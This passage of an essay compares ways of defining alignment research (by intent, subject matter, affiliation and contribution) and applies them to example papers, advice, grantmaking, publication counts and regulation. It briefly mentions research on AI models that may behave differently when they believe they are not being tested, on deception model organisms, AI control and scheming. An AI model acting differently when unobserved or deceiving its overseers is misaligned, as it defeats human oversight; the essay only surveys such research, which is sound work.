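The table applies the four definitions to five cases. The probing paper is a 2017 study by Yonatan Belinkov and others, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as an early example. It examines what translation models learn about morphology, the internal structure of words.

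| Work | Intent | Subject matter | Affiliation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and others' work on circuits in image models (2020) | Unclear | Mostly | Yes | Disputed |
| Belinkov and others' probing of translation models (2017) | No | Partly | No | Perhaps a little |
| Explanations for people refused a loan | No | Depends on the list | No | Little |
| Zeiler and Fergus's method, as used to find a better image classifier (2013) | No | Partly | No | No |
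| Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 in its audit (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four definitions differ most on Olah's work on circuits. Whether it qualifies by intent is unclear because of the mixed motives Ngo described. It mostly qualifies by subject matter, since explainability is on the Observatory's list and mechanistic interpretability is close to the alignment corner of Ngo's grid. It qualifies by affiliation because the safety-motivated interpretability community formed around it. Ngo and Habryka disagree about its contribution.

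The probing paper uses an approach that mechanistic researchers also use, but its question is about language and its authors come from the language-processing community, so it doesn't count as alignment research by intent or affiliation. It partly fits by subject matter. It studies a model's internal representations, which counts in its favor on Ngo's grid, but it looks for familiar linguistic concepts in ordinary use, and the Observatory might say that it doesn't bear directly on safety. It may count by contribution, since Nanda's team regards probes as an effective way to monitor AI systems with little compute, and early probing research may therefore have helped to make AI safer. But Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that mechanistic researchers often reinvent older methods. To the extent that they are right, the older papers contributed less than they could have, because the people who needed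 them hadn't read them.

Research on explaining loan refusals fails by intent because it aims to help the applicant, which is why Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude such work from AI safety. It usually fails by affiliation too, since the researchers usually don't belong to the alignment community. By subject matter, it could well qualify under the Observatory's list, which includes explainability, but Ngo would call it applications research. It may also need no access to the model's internals, since someone can change the income on an application and see whether the answer changes. I rate its contribution as "little" because an explanation meant only for the customer could still reveal a fault that the bank then fixes.

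Zeiler and Fergus's work partly qualifies by subject matter, because their method for tracing a network's outputs to parts of its input is interpretability research. But they used it to find a more accurate classifier, which is an improvement in average performance, and the Observatory is doubtful about papers that rely on benchmark scores. That use fails by intent because its goal was accuracy. It also fails by affiliation, since both were computer-vision researchers and nobody used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" until 2020. It contributes directly to capabilities and hardly at all to safety. If somebody later used the same method to find a dangerous flaw in a model, that use would be classified differently.

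The steering of Sonnet 4.5 qualifies under all four definitions, even though Nanda's team says it wasn't mechanistic interpretability. Its purpose was to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it, which is close to the center of the alignment problem on almost any view. The motives were still mixed, since the work began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

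## Which definition suits which use

The reader who defended the definition by intent in 2024 was trying to give people advice. The reader agreed with Ngo that grants should depend on whether a proposal seems useful for alignment, then asked whether Ngo was proposing something else.

Ngo wants funders to support useful research, but he would look for general traits, such as attention to the worst case, instead of forecasting each project's effects. Both methods judge the proposal and not the person.

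The reader and Ngo disagree partly because they have different uses in mind. The reader wanted a definition for people deciding what to work on, while Ngo tested it on people deciding whom to fund, invite or train. They also disagree about whether these uses will stay separate. Ngo expects workshops, career coaches and funders to apply whatever definition is current, even one meant only as advice.

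### Advice

People choosing their own work can easily apply the intent definition by asking themselves what they intend. They have little reason to lie, since nobody else is checking the answer, though they may still deceive themselves.

However, to choose a project, a researcher who wants to make AI safe also needs some account of how the project would help. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of the research under way in 2023, tries to give such an account, or "theory of change", for each line of work. Redwood's tests of AI control are meant to prevent serious failures by assessing the risk of a company's plans for deploying a model. A researcher could check a week's work against that aim and notice if it no longer served it. The theory of change listed for the interpretability group at EleutherAI, which builds open research tools, is to make "amazing tools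 to push forward the frontier of interpretability". This may be a good reason to build the tools, but it doesn't mention safety. For RLHF and similar methods, the compilers had to write a charitable theory of change themselves, because they hadn't seen any of the companies state one.

Writing down a theory of change takes an hour or two, but it doesn't protect much against self-deception, because a clever person can write one for almost anything, as the WebGPT team did. Showing it to a colleague who doubts the project is a better test. For advice, then, intent is the easiest definition to apply, and expected contribution is the hardest to fool oneself about, provided somebody else reviews the argument.

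Ngo instead thinks the best way to influence researchers is mostly "nerdsniping", which means presenting a problem so interesting that people can't leave it alone. In his view, this requires a community interested in a particular set of concrete topics. Newcomers needn't examine their motives, but whoever builds the community has to choose the topics well.

The reader's advice suits someone who already worries about AI and wants to know what to do, while Ngo's is more likely to attract a talented physicist who has never thought about the subject. But a community built on fascination may work on whatever is most fascinating, which is what Nanda's team fears about undirected interpretability research.

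### Grants

Christiano's call for applications defined the work it wanted by contribution, asking for work that advances alignment more than AI in general. This rule doesn't consider what AI companies will do without the grant, a question that Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) address in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful.

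The largest group, with 31 papers, was about improving human feedback, which companies have commercial reasons to do. In three areas, Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers and didn't expect companies' incentives to improve much. One was model organisms of misalignment, which are small demonstrations of deception or other bad behavior that researchers create to test safety methods. The others were multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks of AI systems interacting, and safety by design, which includes attempts to prove that a system will behave in certain ways. Progress in these areas would probably depend on governments, philanthropists or universities.

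This is close to TW123's test of whether outside incentives already encourage the work. Delaney and colleagues warn that such a test isn't enough to identify good grants. A funder should also ask whether the approach is promising, whether it has other benefits, whether it could do harm and whether the institution is in a good position to do the work. None of these questions is about motive. The last gives affiliation a small, practical role. For example, Delaney and colleagues think universities may be well suited to mechanistic interpretability because it doesn't require the largest models and it produces publishable papers.

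More recent figures suggest that some of these gaps persist, at least in formal publications. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. Of the 2,328 papers on safety, 5 were about model organisms and 45 about multi-agent safety. A lot of safety research appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts, so a funder would need to look there before concluding that nobody is working on these topics.

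A funder who relied on affiliation would overlook most of the people now publishing on safety. The same count's authors could retrieve the full text of 954 safety papers for 2026 and found a connection to a safety organization or funder on their list in only 150. Some of the other papers may have little to do with catastrophe. The authors think efforts to help the field should now aim to improve the quality and relevance of work by researchers who are already interested, not only to increase their number.

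Judging applicants by character is also difficult. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* lists five criteria from Yudkowsky for assessing a project, including trustworthy leadership, commitment to the common good and an "alignment mindset". Its compilers deliberately left them unscored as a reminder of how little people in the field often know about each other.

Affiliation is still the easiest marker for a grantmaker to check, because it is on the applicant's CV. Contribution is the hardest to game, because describing a method differently doesn't change what it does. But applicants can exaggerate the benefits and leave out the harms, so a funder needs reviewers who will look for both. A sensible compromise is to use subject matter to remove applications that clearly have nothing to do with safety, and have reviewers assess the rest. This filter should be lenient, because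 new ideas often don't fit an existing list of topics. As Delaney and colleagues point out, success is hard to predict, so funders should often support projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked.

### Counting

Anyone counting the papers in a field has to apply one rule to thousands of papers by people they don't know. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 "safety and reliability" papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

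| Count | Period | What had to qualify | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | Topic, very broadly defined | About 2% of AI articles |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | Topic, including reliability | 12.5% of generative AI papers from 11 institutions |
| Silva and Oduro | 2025 | Topic, narrowly defined, and importance to the paper | 6.4% of papers at ten conferences |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2026 | Topic | 8.3% of papers at two conferences |
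| The same papers | 2026 | Topic and a tie to a listed organization or funder | About 1.3% |

The counts vary partly because the field has grown. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023 by Silva and Oduro's rule, so a count that stops in 2023 will be low whatever definition it uses. The counts also draw on different collections of papers.

Applying two rules to the same papers shows the effect of the rule more clearly. Silva and Oduro did this with papers that Roytburg and Miller had already classified. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, only 27.3% met Silva and Oduro's definition, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro put another 31% in a separate class for the reliability of narrower systems and counted 32.1% as general machine learning. The two studies agreed much more often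 about ethics, where their classifications matched for 81.1% of papers.

Silva and Oduro also tried something close to a definition by intent. An initial screening by topic found 3,172 safety papers. They then used a language model to check each title and abstract again and judge how central the concern with safety was. This requirement about stated goals excluded papers that mentioned safety only as a side note, almost a third of the total, and left 2,182.

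That requirement was also harder to apply consistently. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the work on a sample with identical instructions, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for deciding whether a paper's topic was either safety or ethics, but 0.46 for deciding whether the concern was central enough. The 0.46 may be too low, because kappa falls when most papers get the same answer. A measure less sensitive to this gave 0.79, and a human who examined 34 of the disagreements sided with the original model in 29. Still, the two models agreed more on topics than on aims.

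Affiliation produces the largest drop in the table, but the size of that drop depends on how one assigns a paper. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* but had at least one author on 107. That paper also estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Some studies combine affiliation and subject matter. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended its collection of AI safety papers with work from a list of 35 labs and various individuals. The list includes MIRI and Redwood, but also Google Research and Meta, which publish mostly on other topics, so someone still had to decide which of their papers concerned safety.

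Counting by contribution has so far proved too hard. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that language models were bad at scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk and that human judgements could contradict each other. A cruder approach is to count only papers on the topics most directly tied to catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk in six years of conferences, or 1.3% of the safety papers.

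A narrow definition can also hide harms that a government would want to know about. Of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. This is partly because the definition assigns most research on social bias to ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the problem, and they also checked the vocabulary of 254 papers that focus on race, regardless of how the papers were classified. Only 3 described the racial harm in terms of safety, although some of the 254 found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether the field calls a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers, not on how severe the harm is. Even if that explanation is wrong, the narrow count is a poor guide to how much research protects people from AI.

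Headcounts also vary with the definition. A list of about 70 technical safety organizations, compiled in 2025, came to roughly 600 full-time staff. In 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* guessed that about 1,000 people were working on RLHF and similar methods alone. The list counted people at organizations known for safety, or in the safety teams of large companies, and allowed 15 for OpenAI. The review counted people by what they did, and most of those who train chatbots on human feedback aren't in a safety team. The review was originally meant to cover only alignment, but its scope was changed to AGI safety when people pointed out that a strict rule would exclude most of the work, including tests of what models can do.

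Defining alignment research covers only one side of the comparison people usually want to make, which is with capabilities research. A popular version compares about 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 machine-learning researchers, which would make capabilities research some 300 times larger. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo's third objection to the usual definitions is that such ratios are very misleading, because most machine-learning research is on narrow applications and belongs on neither side.

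The effect on the ratio can be large. Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 work on applications such as sorting fruit or reading X-rays. That leaves 9,700 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of about 32 to 1. If 1,000 of the 9,700 work on RLHF, reclassifying them as alignment researchers lowers the ratio to less than 7 to 1, even though nobody has changed jobs. I made up the 90,000 figure, and finding the real one would require judging how far each project's results are likely to generalize. Some applied work will also turn out to matter more widely than anyone expected.

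ETO's 2% has a similar weakness, since it compares safety research with all AI research, including applied work. The figure is useful for showing how much attention AI researchers in general give to safety, but it is little help in judging whether safety research is keeping up with the research that makes the most powerful models more capable.

Subject matter is the best marker for counting alignment research. The count takes little work now that a language model can read tens of thousands of abstracts, and other people can repeat it. Affiliation may be easier to use for headcounts, and it is harder to fake than a few words in an abstract, but it measures the size of a community. Authors have had little reason to game these counts so far, though they might add the right keywords if money depended on it. The best protection against misreading is to publish the count for each category separately,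 as Silva and Oduro do with reliability, so that readers who prefer a broader definition can add those counts back.

### Restriction

The reader's definition was never meant for restricting research, and governments may need a more precise one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organized in May 2026 to drive public and private investment in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with capabilities. A government that wanted to enforce that goal could limit capabilities research and exempt safety work, or require companies to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. Under either rule, a company would gain a lot by calling its work safety research.

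It often wouldn't have to lie. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, and their largest category, which includes RLHF, serves both. Labels can also change when the work doesn't, even if nobody is trying to gain an advantage. Strauss, Moure and colleagues first described a set of 1,178 papers as being about "safety and reliability". The journal version of their study, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), describes the same papers as being about "AI risk and reliability". The *Shallow review* complained in 2023 that people misused the word "alignment" because it "attracts money and goodwill", and that "motivated semantic creep" had half ruined the term "AI safety".

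Suppose a law requires AI companies to spend 20% of their research budgets on safety. A company with a $1 billion research budget spends $40 million on detecting deception and controlling untrustworthy models, and $160 million on training models with human feedback. If only the first item counts as safety, the company is at 4% and needs to spend another $160 million. If human feedback also counts, it already meets the requirement. The company could also reclassify $500 million of applied research as product development. This would halve its research budget and raise the narrow figure from 4% to 8% without any more spending on safety.

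Companies might therefore meet a quota with work they want to do anyway. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research was increasingly concentrated on model alignment and on testing and evaluation before deployment. Both can be valuable, but companies also need them to release products that customers will accept. An auditor couldn't rely on publications to check, because companies keep some safety research private, sometimes for good reasons, and would need to see internal accounts and ask what each project was for.

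An exemption from a research limit would be just as hard to write. If it depended on intent, a company could justify a large training run by saying it wanted to study the resulting model, as OpenAI did with its early language models. If it depended on affiliation, the company could move engineers into its safety team, while an unknown researcher at a small university might not qualify. A list of exempt topics would be harder to abuse, but only if it were narrow enough to exclude ordinary product work. An exemption based on contribution would require officials to forecast the effects of research the company understands much better than they do. Tests of whether a method simply makes a model more capable, like those in the *Safetywashing* study, could help in some cases.

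A government could avoid much of this by limiting an activity that it can measure, such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Delaney and colleagues note that many experts link the most severe risks to models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Most research on existing models would then need no exemption, whatever its purpose. This approach still uses a definition by subject matter and method, but it defines the dangerous activity instead of the safe one. It would not cover a clever idea that made small models much more powerful, and it would restrict the occasional safety experiment that needs a large model.

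For those experiments, the government could allow the training run provided the company doesn't sell or deploy the model. The company would then lose much of its reason to relabel a product as research, although it could still use what it had learned in its next product. Similarly, a spending quota would be harder to game if companies paid the money into an independent fund. The fund would face the usual difficulties of giving grants, and outside researchers might lack access to the newest models, but the companies trying to meet the quota wouldn't decide what counts as safety.

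A restriction based on stated intent takes the least work to administer but is the easiest to game. A measured limit on training computation is the hardest to game of the rules considered here. It takes more work to administer because inspectors have to verify how much computation a company has used, but they don't have to decide what counts as alignment research.
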